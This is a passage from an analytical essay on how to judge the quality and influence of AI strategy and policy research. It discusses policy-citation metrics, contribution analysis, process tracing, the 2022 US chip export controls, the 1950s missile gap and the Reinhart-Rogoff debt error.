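Szomszor and Adie also tried cut-offs at the 75th and 99th percentiles. Only 15 of the 36 subjects had a significant correlation at any of the three cut-offs, and some of those correlations probably arose by chance, since most subjects were tested two or three times. Law and politics, which are among the subjects closest to AI strategy research, had no significant correlations. Adie founded Overton, and the company that runs it paid for the study, so he and Szomszor deserve credit for publishing so many weak results.

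The test was hard for policy citations to pass because many case studies describe effects that have nothing to do with policy. Szomszor and Adie would have preferred to leave those out but couldn't identify their grades. The correlations might be higher if only case studies about policy were included. But even a perfect correlation would only show that policy citations are a good measure of impact, not of research quality, because the panels were grading what the research had achieved outside universities.

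Bornmann and Haunschild (2019), in *Can We Use Altmetrics to Measure Societal Impact?*, describe a study of two groups of papers from the same assessment. One group had 120,784 papers that universities submitted for their academic quality, and the other had 11,822 papers named in case studies. Policy documents mentioned the case study papers significantly more often, while academics cited the first group more. If policy citations mainly reflected academic quality, we would expect policy documents to mention the first group more often too.

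Part of this difference may be circular. Szomszor and Adie note that many case studies offer citations in policy documents as evidence of impact, so universities may have chosen some papers for case studies because policy documents had cited them. Bornmann and Haunschild also found only a weak correlation between the case studies' grades and web indicators such as policy mentions.

The 5,703 papers in both groups did best overall. Academics cited them as often as the rest of the first group, and policy documents mentioned them more often than the other case study papers. Universities had put these papers forward twice, so they were presumably unusually strong. The results therefore do not suggest that academic quality and policy attention are opposed.

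A better test of quality would use the grades that panels gave to individual papers. Thelwall and colleagues compared provisional grades from the 2021 assessment with several web indicators for 67,030 articles. They did not report results for policy mentions, so their study is only a benchmark for what such indicators can do. The number of people who tweeted about an article had an average correlation of 0.18 with its grade, and the correlation was above 0.3 in eight of the 34 subjects. Academic citations did better than any of the web indicators, none of which Thelwall and colleagues considered strong enough to "measure" quality. The true relationships may be somewhat stronger, because academics had submitted what they considered their best work, which left few poor articles for comparison.

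Repeating this test with policy citations would show whether policymakers recognise careful work only if it used grades for rigour alone. The REF's definition of significance includes influence on policy, so a correlation of, say, 0.3 between policy citations and overall grades could arise even if the citations had no connection with rigour.

### Retracted papers in policy documents

Retracted papers allow a more direct check of whether policy citation indicates quality. Journals usually retract a paper because they have found a serious error or misconduct, so if citation were a good sign of quality, policy documents should cite few retracted papers. In *The Spread of Retracted Research into Policy Literature*, Malkov, Yaqub and Siepel (2023) searched three databases and found that policy documents had cited 2.3% of the retracted papers.

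The rate for retracted papers is lower than the 3.9% that Fang and colleagues found for publications in general, but higher than the 0.3% and 1.1% found by two earlier studies that Murat and colleagues describe. Those two studies used Altmetric's smaller collection of policy documents. Retracted papers seem roughly as likely as ordinary ones to be cited in policy documents.

If the officer took 3.9% and 2.3% at face value, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.7, and a citation would raise her estimate that a paper is sound from 30% to 42%. But the comparison is rough. Malkov and colleagues searched more databases than Fang and colleagues, which probably helped them find more citations. The mix of subjects could also differ. If most of the retracted papers were biomedical, the right comparison would be with the 5.7% of biomedical publications that policy documents cite. The ratio would then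 be about 2.5, and a citation would raise her estimate to 52%.

Three independent citations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.7, would multiply the odds by about 4.9 and raise her estimate from 30% to 68%. But policy documents often cite other policy documents, and an author who finds a paper in another document's bibliography may cite it without checking it. If two of the three citations were added this way, they would add almost nothing to the evidence from the first.

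The 2.3% is not fair grounds for calling policy writers careless, because some of them may have cited a paper before its retraction, when there was no public sign of trouble. The papers had also passed peer review, and even an expert who reads a paper closely may have no way to tell that somebody invented the data. Scientists miss retractions too. *Continued use of retracted papers* examined a sample of 13,252 passages from the biomedical literature that cited papers after their retraction, and found that only 5.4% acknowledged it.

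Retracted papers are also an extreme case. Policy authors might be bad at spotting fraud but good at noticing implausible assumptions, which are the more common problem in AI strategy research. Nobody could use retractions to test this, because most AI strategy reports never appear in a journal that could retract them. If a think tank's forecast turns out to rest on a mistake, the report may stay on its website unchanged, and other organisations can go on citing it.

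### What a citation does in a document

All of these studies count each citation as one, whatever the authors of the policy document used it for. Suppose a government publishes a white paper that proposes compulsory safety tests for advanced AI models. It could cite a think tank's report on testing in several ways:

| Use | What the white paper does | What it suggests about the report |
|---|---|---|
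| Evidence relied on | Takes the cost of the tests from the report's estimates | Officials found the estimates credible enough to use |
| Background | Lists the report among recent publications on AI risk | Officials knew that it existed |
| Support for a decision already made | Cites the report in favour of tests that the minister announced months earlier | Its conclusion was convenient |
| Criticism | Explains why the government rejects the report's proposal | Officials thought it worth answering, but wrong |

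Overton would count each of the four cases as one citation. Only the first is much evidence that anyone judged the report sound, and the last is evidence that someone judged it and disagreed.

A few researchers have read policy documents to see which uses of citations are common. *Quantifying the Relevance of Youth Research Cited in the US Policy Documents* (Mokarrama and Alhoori, 2025) summarises several of these studies. The largest, by Yu and colleagues, covered 885 policy documents. Nearly a third of the mentions of scholarly work summarised research findings, and about another third supported a claim about policy. Zardo and Collie looked at documents about compensation for transport injuries in Victoria, Australia, and found that every reference supported the policy in question, though few of the references were to research.

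In *Does citation matter?*, Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues (2018) examined childhood obesity policies that the Australian state of New South Wales produced between 2000 and 2015. They recorded where each document cited research and in what context. Mokarrama and Alhoori report that about half of the references were to obesity research, most of it cited to support the documents' claims.

Support for a claim is a difficult category, because it covers both evidence that led officials to a view and evidence they looked for afterwards. The sentence and footnote can be identical in both cases, so someone who codes the finished text cannot see which came first. These studies therefore cannot be used to estimate how many citations are symbolic.

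They do suggest that officials seldom cite research in order to disagree with it, at least in these Australian documents. The research they cite may therefore be a one-sided selection. Hart (2023), in *The risks of using research based evidence in policymaking*, a post first published on Overton's own blog, describes an International Monetary Fund document on low-carbon policy that cites a 2010 paper but none of the research that disproves it. A reader of that document would have no reason to suspect a problem with the paper, and Overton would still add the citation to the paper's count.

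Mokarrama and Alhoori tested whether cited research is even relevant to the policy documents that cite it. They collected research on children and young people cited in US policy documents, and obtained usable copies of 2,301 articles and 2,818 of the documents. They used language models to score how similar each article was in meaning to the documents that cited it, and concluded that most of the articles were relevant. This is some evidence against the worry that policy authors pad their bibliographies with unrelated papers. But the method compares subject matter, so a document that got a study's findings backwards could still score well.

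An officer interested in a single report can do better than any of these methods by reading the passages that cite it. There will usually be very few, since Szomszor and Adie found that 58% of papers from 2010 to 2014 with any policy citations had only one. A passage that uses a particular estimate and mentions its limits suggests that somebody read the report carefully. If the report is listed in a footnote with nine others, she can conclude little more than that the writers knew it existed.

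A reader can also check who wrote the citing document. Furnas and Wang found that the two American parties seldom cite the same papers, which suggests that an organisation's politics affect what it cites. If a think tank that usually opposes regulation cites a report in favour of compulsory tests and relies on its cost estimates, it is less likely to have done so for political convenience than a group that had campaigned for the tests.

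## Tracing whether research changed a decision

Even when a white paper relies on a report's figures, officials might have made the same decision without the report. They may have made up their minds before reading it, or heard the same argument from a lobbyist. Finding out requires reconstructing how the decision was made. People who evaluate aid programmes and advocacy campaigns regularly face this problem, and AI strategy researchers could borrow their methods.

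### Three claims about influence

A think tank that says its research "shaped" a rule may be making any of three claims:

- The rule resembles what the research proposed.
- The research was among the causes of the rule.
- The rule would not have happened without the research.

Comparing a report with a policy can show that they are similar, but similarity is weak evidence that the report influenced the policy. People who face the same problem often think of the same solution, and researchers sometimes get their proposals from officials. Dates can rule out some claims of influence, since a report that came out after the decision can't have caused it unless officials saw a draft.

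The claim that the rule would not have happened without the research is much harder to test. An evaluator can't observe that version of events and can only argue about it from what else was going on at the time.

Saying that research was one of several causes of a decision is a weaker claim than saying it caused the decision alone. *Making causal claims*, a post on the evaluation website MandE NEWS, summarises how John Mayne, a former Canadian government auditor, interprets the weaker claim. A programme is usually neither necessary nor sufficient for a result, but it can be a necessary part of a set of causes that were sufficient together. Mayne calls such a programme a contributory cause.

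Suppose an accident makes a minister want compulsory safety tests for AI models, a think tank has published a workable list of tests, and parliament has time for a bill. Together these are enough to produce a law, but the accident and the free time would not be enough without the list, so the list is a contributory cause. Now suppose a standards body was about to publish a nearly identical list. The think tank still contributed to the law, but the law would have passed without it, because the minister would have waited a month and used the standards body's list.

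Which claim matters depends on the foundation officer's question. If she wants to know what her grant achieved, the answer in this example is that the law came a month earlier. If she is using the law as evidence that the list was good, the standards body's plans matter less than whether officials examined the think tank's list and chose it. Their choice would have been stronger evidence if they had compared both lists and preferred the think tank's.

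### The six steps of contribution analysis

Contribution analysis is Mayne's method for testing whether a piece of work was among the causes of a change. *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026) says that Mayne introduced it in 1999 as a practical way to make monitoring data more useful to managers, and later developed it into a way of investigating causes where an experiment is impractical. Each of its six steps has to produce something the next can use.

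1. **A specific question.** "Did our work matter?" is too vague to answer. "Did our report help persuade the ministry to propose compulsory tests?" is better. The evaluator also decides how confident the answer needs to be, and checks whether a contribution is plausible at all given the size of the effort and the other forces at work. If it isn't, there is little point in going on.
2. **A theory of change.** This is a chain of events from the research to the decision, with the assumptions behind each link. Officials received the report, it changed what they thought about testing, they advised the minister accordingly, and the minister took the advice. In their version for advocacy work, Kane, Levine and colleagues, in *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, also have evaluators write down rival explanations at this point. The ministry may have been copying a foreign law, for example, or a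 large AI company may have lobbied for tests that its smaller competitors would struggle to afford.
3. **The existing evidence.** The evaluator collects what is already available on whether each event happened, whether the assumptions hold, and how strong the other influences were.
4. **A first contribution story, with its weak points.** The story explains what role the research played. The evaluator then looks for links with little evidence behind them, and for people involved who disagree with the account.
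5. **New evidence about the weak points.** If nobody knows whether the minister's advisers read the report, the evaluator interviews them. If the foreign law looks like a serious rival, she finds out when the ministry began to study it.
6. **A revised story.** It may give the research a smaller role than the first version did, or none. If important links are still weak, the evaluator goes back to the fourth step.

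An evaluator can stop collecting evidence partway along the chain if the later links are already established. Mayne's example is a vaccination programme, which only needs to show that it delivered the vaccinations, because earlier programmes have established that vaccination produces immunity. Most of the annual reports described earlier show only that a think tank delivered its briefings, which isn't enough, because nobody has established that briefings normally change policy.

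Delahais and Toulemonde, two experienced evaluators quoted by Nielsen and Lemire, found the full method so demanding that they could not promise a rigorous analysis of "more than a few causal issues". *Tools and Tips for Implementing Contribution Analysis* (Hopkins, 2021) draws on five evaluations of advocacy that Hopkins worked on at Itad, a consultancy. Her teams never managed to follow the method's steps in order. When she asked an audience at a UK Evaluation Society conference whether anybody had fully carried them out in sequence, nobody raised a hand.

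The shortage of time most affects the testing of rival explanations. Hopkins says there is rarely enough money to investigate more than a handful in depth, and that by the fifth step everyone is tired and drawn towards the first draft of the story. This is a serious weakness, because a contribution story with untested rivals is not much better than the annual report it was supposed to check. One of her remedies is to make a different team member the "bias detector" at each session, to challenge colleagues' claims.

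### What counts as good contribution analysis

As contribution analysis spread, evaluators began to mean different things by it. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, which assesses the bank's own work, found that its evaluators underused the method or applied it inconsistently. In response, *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* (Ton, Delahais and colleagues, 2026), written for the group, describes what a good application looks like at each step, based on workshops with experienced practitioners.

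The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group recommends explaining how a change came about before explaining how the programme contributed to it. An evaluator of an AI strategy report would first explain how a ministry came to favour tests, and might not need to mention the report to do so.

The group also wants evaluators to keep refining their theory as they compare it with the evidence and with alternative explanations. This is sensible because the first theory is often wrong. But an evaluator who revises her theory whenever a fact contradicts it can end up with one that no fact could have refuted. If interviews show that officials never read the report, she might decide that it influenced them through the press. That could be true, but she would need new evidence for it, such as an official who remembers a particular article.

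Another standard is to include people with different perspectives, especially those whom the programme directly affected. This seems to conflict with Mayne's argument in *Revisiting Contribution Analysis* (2019) that stakeholders' opinions about whether a programme contributed are not central to reaching a conclusion. The two positions are compatible if the evaluator relies on interviews for facts more than for opinions about influence. An official can say when she first saw a proposal and who else was pushing for it. The evaluator can compare these facts with other accounts, and they are much stronger evidence than the official's opinion that the think tank was "very influential".

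### Starting from the decision

Episode studies begin with a policy change and work backwards to its causes, whereas contribution analysis can begin with the research and follow its effects forwards. The Overseas Development Institute (ODI), a London development think tank, used episode studies to examine how research affects policy. *Episode Studies*, ODI's short guide to the method, argues that tracking research forwards "probably overemphasises" its importance compared with other factors. Someone who follows a report from its launch will find the meetings where officials discussed it, but may never hear about those where they discussed something else.

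The researcher first chooses a clear policy change. She then builds a timeline of the decisions, documents and events that led to it, and identifies the people involved. She uses documents, interviews and workshops to study why each decision was made and how much research influenced it compared with other factors. When accounts conflict, she checks again with the people she interviewed.

Interviews can also be unreliable. ODI warns that people may "re-write history" after a few years, depending on whether they now regard the policy as a success or a failure. Researchers may also unknowingly choose a biased set of informants. Hopkins points out that some decision-makers are reluctant to credit outsiders, so interviews can understate influence. They can also exaggerate it, because a think tank may want to impress its donors.

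In one study, ODI tried to find out where the idea for Poverty Reduction Strategy Papers had come from. In September 1999 the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) began requiring governments of poor countries to write these plans to qualify for debt relief and cheap loans.

According to a 2004 briefing paper from ODI, the most important part of the context was that several controversies had become urgent at the same time. The Asian financial crisis of 1997 and the failures of structural adjustment in Africa had made people question the purpose of the two institutions. Campaigners wanted faster and deeper debt relief. The World Bank's president, James Wolfensohn, had announced a new framework for aid and needed a way to put it into practice. Strategy papers partly addressed all of these problems, so people who disagreed about what was wrong could still support them.

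Academic research helped, often indirectly, to shift the development debate towards poverty and participation. Applied studies of lending and debt relief then gave officials practical recommendations. Officials found these studies especially credible when aid institutions had commissioned them, the analysis was rigorous, and the language was familiar. Uganda's good experience with an earlier plan of this kind also did much to convince policymakers that the model could work.

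Booth (2001), in *PRSP Processes in Eight African Countries*, gives research less credit, calling the strategy papers an "almost accidental by-product" of the expanded debt relief scheme. His description and ODI's account can both be right. Debt relief may explain why the two institutions needed a new condition for their money in 1999, and research may explain why they chose a poverty plan. Research would then have contributed much more to the policy's form than to its existence.

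ODI concluded from its studies that research quality matters for uptake, but the studies are weak evidence for this. The four main episode studies all began with a policy or approach that somebody had adopted. Rigorous research may have helped in these cases, but the studies could not show how often equally rigorous research had no influence, or how often careless research was taken up. Working backwards from a decision is a good way to explain it, but it gives a poor estimate of how selective decision-makers are.

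ODI later combined working backwards and forwards in a method called RAPID outcome assessment, after its Research and Policy in Development programme. BetterEvaluation's *RAPID outcome assessment* describes three stages. Evaluators first read documents and talk informally to people involved in the project. They then hold a workshop where project staff, stakeholders and outside experts place events and changes in people's behaviour on a timeline, and draw lines between those they think are connected. Finally, the evaluators interview key people to check these connections.

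One team used the method on the Smallholder Dairy Project, a British-funded research and development project that ran in Kenya from 1997 to 2004. They worked backwards from changes in dairy policy, followed the project forwards from its start, and separately examined how the behaviour of government departments, companies and other groups had changed. On the finished chart, the colour of each line showed direct, indirect or outside influence, and a number referred to a written account of the evidence. Readers can easily tell documented connections from guesses. But project staff at a workshop may agree on a connection that is wrong, and BetterEvaluation says that claims from interviews and focus groups almost certainly need independent verification.

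### Which clues matter most

All of these methods produce clues, some much stronger than others. Process tracing tests each link in a causal chain by looking for the clues that link would be expected to leave. Beach and Raimondo, in a paper for the World Bank's evaluators, describe it as "uniquely suited" to assessing contributions. According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group, one advantage is that it lets evaluators present the strength of their evidence transparently.

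Two process-tracing tests are especially useful. In a hoop test, the evaluator looks for evidence that must exist if the claim is true. If a report influenced the first draft of a white paper, somebody involved in the draft must have come across the report or its argument beforehand. Failing this test makes the claim very unlikely, but passing it doesn't prove much, because officials come across many reports that don't affect them. In a smoking-gun test, the evaluator looks for evidence that would be very hard to explain if the claim were false, such as a draft that repeats an unusual arithmetical mistake from the report. Most true claims leave no evidence this strong, so failing to find it barely weakens the claim.

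Both tests can be written as likelihood ratios. Suppose the evaluator starts with a 50% estimate that the report influenced the draft, and uses these invented probabilities:

| Clue | Chance of the clue if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Estimate if she finds the clue | Estimate if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafters had come across the report or its argument | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
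| Draft repeats the report's mistake | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

The copied mistake is excellent evidence of the report's influence, better than any other clue. But it should also lower the officer's opinion of the report's quality, because it indicates that the report contained an error and that officials did not catch it.

### The October 2022 chip export controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule requiring licences for exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and for equipment to make advanced chips there. People in AI governance often give this rule as an example of AI strategy research changing policy. It is a good case for an episode study, although the public record contains only part of the evidence such a study would need.

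Three weeks before the rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". In late August the government had already told the chip designers Nvidia and AMD that they needed licences to sell their best AI chips to China. Officials had therefore probably settled much of the policy by the summer, and research that appeared later can't have influenced those decisions much.

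Several relevant reports appeared well before then. In December 2019, Saif Khan recommended controls on chipmaking equipment in a CSET report, *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States and its Allies*. In April 2020, he and Carrick Flynn developed the idea in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, made a similar recommendation in its final report in March 2021. It wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips and to work with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of the equipment.

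Some of the people behind this work then went into government. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director and a member of the commission, joined the White House in 2021 and left in mid-2022 to run RAND. Tarun Chhabra, a CSET senior fellow, took charge of technology and national security at the National Security Council, and Khan also joined the council's staff. Because Matheny belonged to both CSET and the commission, the commission's report and CSET's papers are not independent sources of the idea.

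But American officials began restricting China's access to chips before CSET existed. In 2015 the Commerce Department stopped Intel from supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer. In 2018, according to a later Reuters report, the Trump administration began pressing the Dutch government to block the sale of an advanced chipmaking machine to China. The administration then restricted the Chinese technology company Huawei's access to chips and, in December 2020, placed controls on SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. These actions reflected concerns about Chinese military power, and the Bureau of Industry and Security also gave military reasons for the October 2022 rule. Another possible cause of the rule is the news in July 2022 that SMIC had made more advanced chips than many people expected.

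In the table below, "strong" means dated public documents or known careers establish the link. "Moderate" means the public facts fit the link but also fit a rival explanation, and "weak" means a rival explanation fits them at least as well. The UK Evaluation Society's *Quality of Evidence Rubrics* (2023) are fuller, with eight criteria for judging evidence about causes in a single case.

| Link | Public evidence | Grade |
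|---|---|---|
| Researchers proposed similar controls before the decision | Reports from 2019 to 2021 | Strong |
| The rule resembles their proposals | Close on equipment, looser on chips | Strong for equipment, moderate for chips |
| Officials working on technology policy knew the research | Some had written it or worked with its authors | Strong |
| The research affected what officials chose | The timing and careers fit, but so do earlier policy and military concerns | Moderate |
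| There would have been no such rule without the research | Officials had already imposed several similar controls | Weak |

The policy resembles the research less closely on chips. As their title suggests, Khan and Flynn wanted to deny China the equipment so that it would remain dependent on imported chips, which democracies could then refuse to particular users. The October rule instead restricted the best AI chips for the whole country. In his speech, Sullivan also abandoned the idea that a two-generation lead would be enough. These differences make it unlikely that officials simply copied a published plan. They don't show that officials ignored the research, since Khan and his colleagues may have changed their minds once they were in government.

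The careers are mostly a hoop test for influence, though they look like the best evidence of it. Khan would have known his own papers even if the decision had come entirely from the military or the Commerce Department. Causation may also run the other way, because an administration that already wanted tougher chip controls would hire people who had studied them. If Khan's advice did matter, it may have been because of his expertise more than anything CSET published. This would fit Dafoe's guess that most of the value of AI governance research lies in the people who do it.

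Still, people who had spent two years studying chip supply chains probably influenced the chip policy made by the offices they worked in, at least in which equipment and chips the government thought worth controlling. BlueDot Impact says CSET "arguably" established chips as a lever, and that caution seems about right. Given the earlier controls, the government would probably have tightened them somewhat further anyway, but without this research it might have done so later or with less attention to AI.

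Better evidence could change these grades. Conclusive evidence might be an internal memo that takes its list of equipment from a CSET paper and explains why officials rejected another list. Interviews with Commerce Department officials who had no ties to CSET would also help, especially if they remembered changing their minds. Interviewers would need to be careful, because the controls are now famous and controversial, which gives supporters a reason to claim credit and critics a reason to blame the researchers.

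The chain ends at the decision because whether the controls later slowed Chinese AI does not change how the rule came about.

If the memo did turn up and proved that officials had taken the list from CSET, the foundation officer would know that the paper had influenced the rule, but not whether Khan was right about how hard it would be for China to make the equipment on its own. To judge that, she would have to examine his evidence about the equipment industry. The same methods can trace the influence of bad advice equally well, and Hopkins recommends using them to find out why something bad happened so that people can prevent it next time.

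## Influential policy research later judged mistaken

Governments have sometimes taken up research that turned out to be badly wrong. Two well-documented examples are American estimates of a "missile gap" in the late 1950s and a 2010 economics paper about public debt. Respected experts produced both, and leading politicians used them. Checking the missile estimates required secret evidence, but any reader could have recalculated the averages in one of the debt paper's tables.

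### The missile gap

In April 1957 President Eisenhower's National Security Council ordered several studies of how to protect civilians from nuclear attack. The council assigned one to a panel of outside experts led by H. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who had helped found RAND. More than ninety people took part, and the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the panel lists the president of Brookings among its leaders.

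The committee, formally the Security Resources Panel (1957), looked well beyond shelters. On 7 November, five weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, it told the Council that the Soviets had probably overtaken the United States in developing intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and that by 1959 they would probably have enough to threaten the bombers of the Strategic Air Command, the main American deterrent. The panel recommended keeping bombers ready to take off within 7 to 22 minutes, building a first force of 600 ICBMs instead of 80, and providing fallout shelters across the country. It estimated that the most urgent measures would cost $19 billion over five years and the rest $25 billion, when the annual defence budget was $38 billion.

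The evidence for this forecast was thin. Sputnik proved that the Soviets could build a powerful rocket, but nobody in Washington knew how many missiles they would deploy. Intelligence agencies had to guess from what Soviet industry seemed able to produce. A 1960 *National Intelligence Estimate* set out three possible Soviet missile programmes, and even the smallest would have let the Soviets devastate the main American cities at some point in 1961.

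The table shows how the figures for 1961 changed. The 1960 projections come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Who made the estimate, and when | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 |

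The Air Force, which would operate the American ICBMs, consistently gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. A reader who saw the figures side by side had reason to ask how far each agency's budget had affected its judgment, though the pattern doesn't prove that anybody was dishonest.

Eisenhower was not convinced by the Gaither report. His administration did not endorse or carry out its recommendations, apart from a slight increase in defence spending, according to the foreword of the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976), a congressional reprint of the report. He had seen photographs from secret U-2 flights over the Soviet Union, which had not found a large missile force, but he could not say so publicly without revealing the flights.

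Eisenhower's opponents were more receptive to the Gaither Report. A story in the *Washington Post* made most of its recommendations public, and John F. Kennedy campaigned partly on the missile gap in 1960. As president, he obtained more money for many of the strategic weapons the panel had wanted to expand, though not for a large shelter programme. So Eisenhower, who had the best information, adopted the least of the report, and Kennedy made the most use of the gap before he had full access to the evidence.

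It is hard to say how much the research contributed to this build-up. The senator who introduced the 1976 reprint counted the Gaither report among the most influential documents in modern American strategy, but the foreword says the report had little immediate effect on weapons or civil defence. Kennedy's administration kept building missiles after it learned that the gap did not exist. In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), the historian Desmond Ball attributes the size of the force largely to domestic politics and bargaining with the armed services. If he is right, the gap was partly a justification for a policy that didn't depend on it being real.

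Some government officials had doubts before the election. The estimate current in early 1960 projected 35 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 by mid-1961. In April 1960 a small group of intelligence officers reported that the only operational site was the test range at Tyuratam. The agencies responded by setting up a permanent group to search more thoroughly.

In August 1960, the United States recovered its first film from a CORONA spy satellite. Satellite photographs then showed that many suspected missile sites had no missiles. By September 1961, the agencies judged that they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs. Their new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), reduced the number to 10–25 launchers. The published text omits most passages about sources, but a CIA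 essay credits spies and intercepted communications as well as photographs. Even the new figure was probably too high, since later evidence suggests there were about half a dozen launchers.

The agencies also explained why the earlier projections had failed. The first Soviet ICBM was powerful but cumbersome, so in about 1958 Soviet leaders probably decided to build only a few and wait for a better model. American analysts had judged Soviet capabilities roughly correctly but misjudged Soviet plans. They had done much better on shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe, for which the new evidence supported their earlier estimate of 250 to 300 launchers.

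The Gaither report was classified, but a careful reader with clearance could have found several weaknesses in it in 1957. The panel admitted having "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities and said its timetable of the threat rested on "assumed Russian programs". It warned that Soviet military spending might reach double the American level within a decade, but this projection assumed that Soviet spending would keep growing as it had in the 1950s while American spending stayed constant.

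The panel also noticed that the Soviets had recently built few long-range bombers, and reasonably took this as a probable sign that they were shifting their effort to missiles. But a large bomber fleet would have alarmed the panel too, so it is hard to see what the Soviets could have done to reassure it. The public could not raise these objections because the government kept the report secret until 1973.

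Some of the advice was good even though the forecast was wrong. Keeping bombers ready to take off quickly also protected them from Soviet bombers, which already existed. Preparing for an uncertain threat can also be sensible if the preparation is cheap and the threat is severe. The 600 missiles were much harder to justify on these grounds, because the panel wanted them specifically to match the expected Soviet force.

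### The 90% debt threshold

After the 2008 financial crisis, many governments had large debts and disagreed about how quickly to reduce them. *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), by the prominent economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, seemed to offer a clear answer. Reinhart and Rogoff found little connection between public debt and economic growth until debt reached 90% of a country's annual output (GDP). Above that level, growth was much lower.

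For "Growth in a Time of Debt" (2010), Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff compiled new data on 44 countries, going back about two centuries. To get the paper's best-known result, they took 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009, sorted each country's years into four groups by the ratio of debt to GDP, and compared average growth across the groups. The average growth rates they published were 4.1% where debt was below 30% of GDP, 2.8% in both middle groups, and −0.1% where debt was above 90%. Median growth fell less above the 90% level, by about one percentage point.

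Reinhart and Rogoff's comparison of debt and growth could not show that debt caused slow growth. A recession reduces tax revenue and raises spending, so slow growth also causes debt. They wrote that they would "simply look at" the connection, but elsewhere in the paper they called it an effect of debt on growth.

Politicians took up the finding quickly. *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013) documents much of this uptake. Reinhart and Rogoff's paper was the only evidence about debt and growth cited in a 2013 budget plan by Paul Ryan, the Republican chair of the House Budget Committee. He said it had found "conclusive empirical evidence" that debt above 90% of GDP harms growth, and the House of Representatives passed the plan. George Osborne, the British finance minister, and Olli Rehn, the European Commission's leading economic official,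 also cited the paper frequently. Reinhart testified to committees in both houses of Congress. By April 2013 Google Scholar listed more than 500 works by other people that mentioned the paper.

These politicians may have already favoured spending cuts and used the paper more to justify them than to decide on them. But the paper had nearly every kind of uptake that a think tank could list in an annual report.

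The correction began when Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, repeatedly failed to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's results from the data on their website. The World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013) quotes his professor Robert Pollin, who at first assumed that the student was wrong and the eminent economists were right. In April 2013 Reinhart and Rogoff sent Herndon their working spreadsheet, and within two weeks he, Pollin and Michael Ash had published a critique.

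They found three main faults:

1. **The spreadsheet range.** A formula that should have averaged rows 30 to 49 stopped at row 44. This left out the first five countries in alphabetical order, which were Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Belgium mattered most, because it had 25 years of debt above 90% and grew by an average of 2.6% in those years.
2. **The missing years.** The calculation omitted the late 1940s for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when all three had high debt and mostly grew quickly. It included the same years for the United States, whose economy shrank in three of the four as it demobilised after the war. For New Zealand, only 1951 remained in the high-debt group, and its economy shrank by 7.6% that year.
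3. **The weighting.** Reinhart and Rogoff averaged each country's growth within a group and then gave every country equal weight. New Zealand's one bad year therefore counted as much as Britain's 19 years of high debt, in which growth averaged 2.4%.

The faults did much more damage together than separately, as the recalculations by Herndon and colleagues show:

| Faults in the calculation | Average growth with debt above 90% |
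|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet range only | 1.9% |
| Missing years only | 1.9% |
| Weighting only | 1.9% |
| Missing years and weighting | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three, plus a copying error in New Zealand's figure | −0.1% |

The Excel mistake alone lowers the average by only 0.3 points, although the World Economic Forum and many others have blamed it for the negative figure. New Zealand's 1951 recession lowered the average far more, because the missing years left 1951 as the country's only observation and the weighting then made that one year one-seventh of the result. The other six countries in the original calculation average about 1.2%.

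Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error within days but defended most of their other choices. They denied leaving out data selectively, saying their dataset was still incomplete in 2010. They also defended giving each country equal weight. This defense has some merit, since 19 consecutive years in one country are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. Herndon and colleagues acknowledge this argument but point out that the original paper never made it.

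Reinhart and Rogoff added that they had always put more emphasis on medians, which one extreme year affects less. But in their corrected figures from May 2013, median growth fell only from 2.9% in the group just below the threshold to 2.5% above it, compared with a drop from 2.9% to 1.6% in the original paper.

The corrected averages still showed a modest association between high debt and slower growth. Countries with debt above 90% grew about one percentage point more slowly than those with debt between 60% and 90%. In a 2012 paper with Vincent Reinhart, the two economists had looked only at periods when debt stayed above 90% for more than five years, and had also found growth about one point lower. The NBER's *Debt Overhangs* explains that this restriction was meant to exclude ordinary recessions. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, says that a large majority of studies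 find a threshold between 75% and 100%, and that all but two find a negative relationship at high debt.

Herndon and colleagues found no sudden drop in growth at 90%, and between 2000 and 2009 the countries above 90% grew slightly faster than those just below it. As Mind Matters (2024) notes, American debt passed 90% of GDP in 2010 and has since gone well above 100%. The American economy has still grown by roughly 2% a year on average. One country is weak evidence about debt and growth in general, but this one is relevant because Ryan's budget was for the United States.

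Outsiders could not have found the faulty formula in 2010, because Reinhart and Rogoff had not released the spreadsheet. However, some signs of the error were in print. One table lists growth from 1790 to 2009 in 14 countries with debt above 90% of GDP, and gives the average as 1.7%. The 14 figures actually average 2.0%, but leaving out Australia, Belgium and Canada gives 1.7%. A reader with a calculator could therefore have found the error and identified the missing countries.

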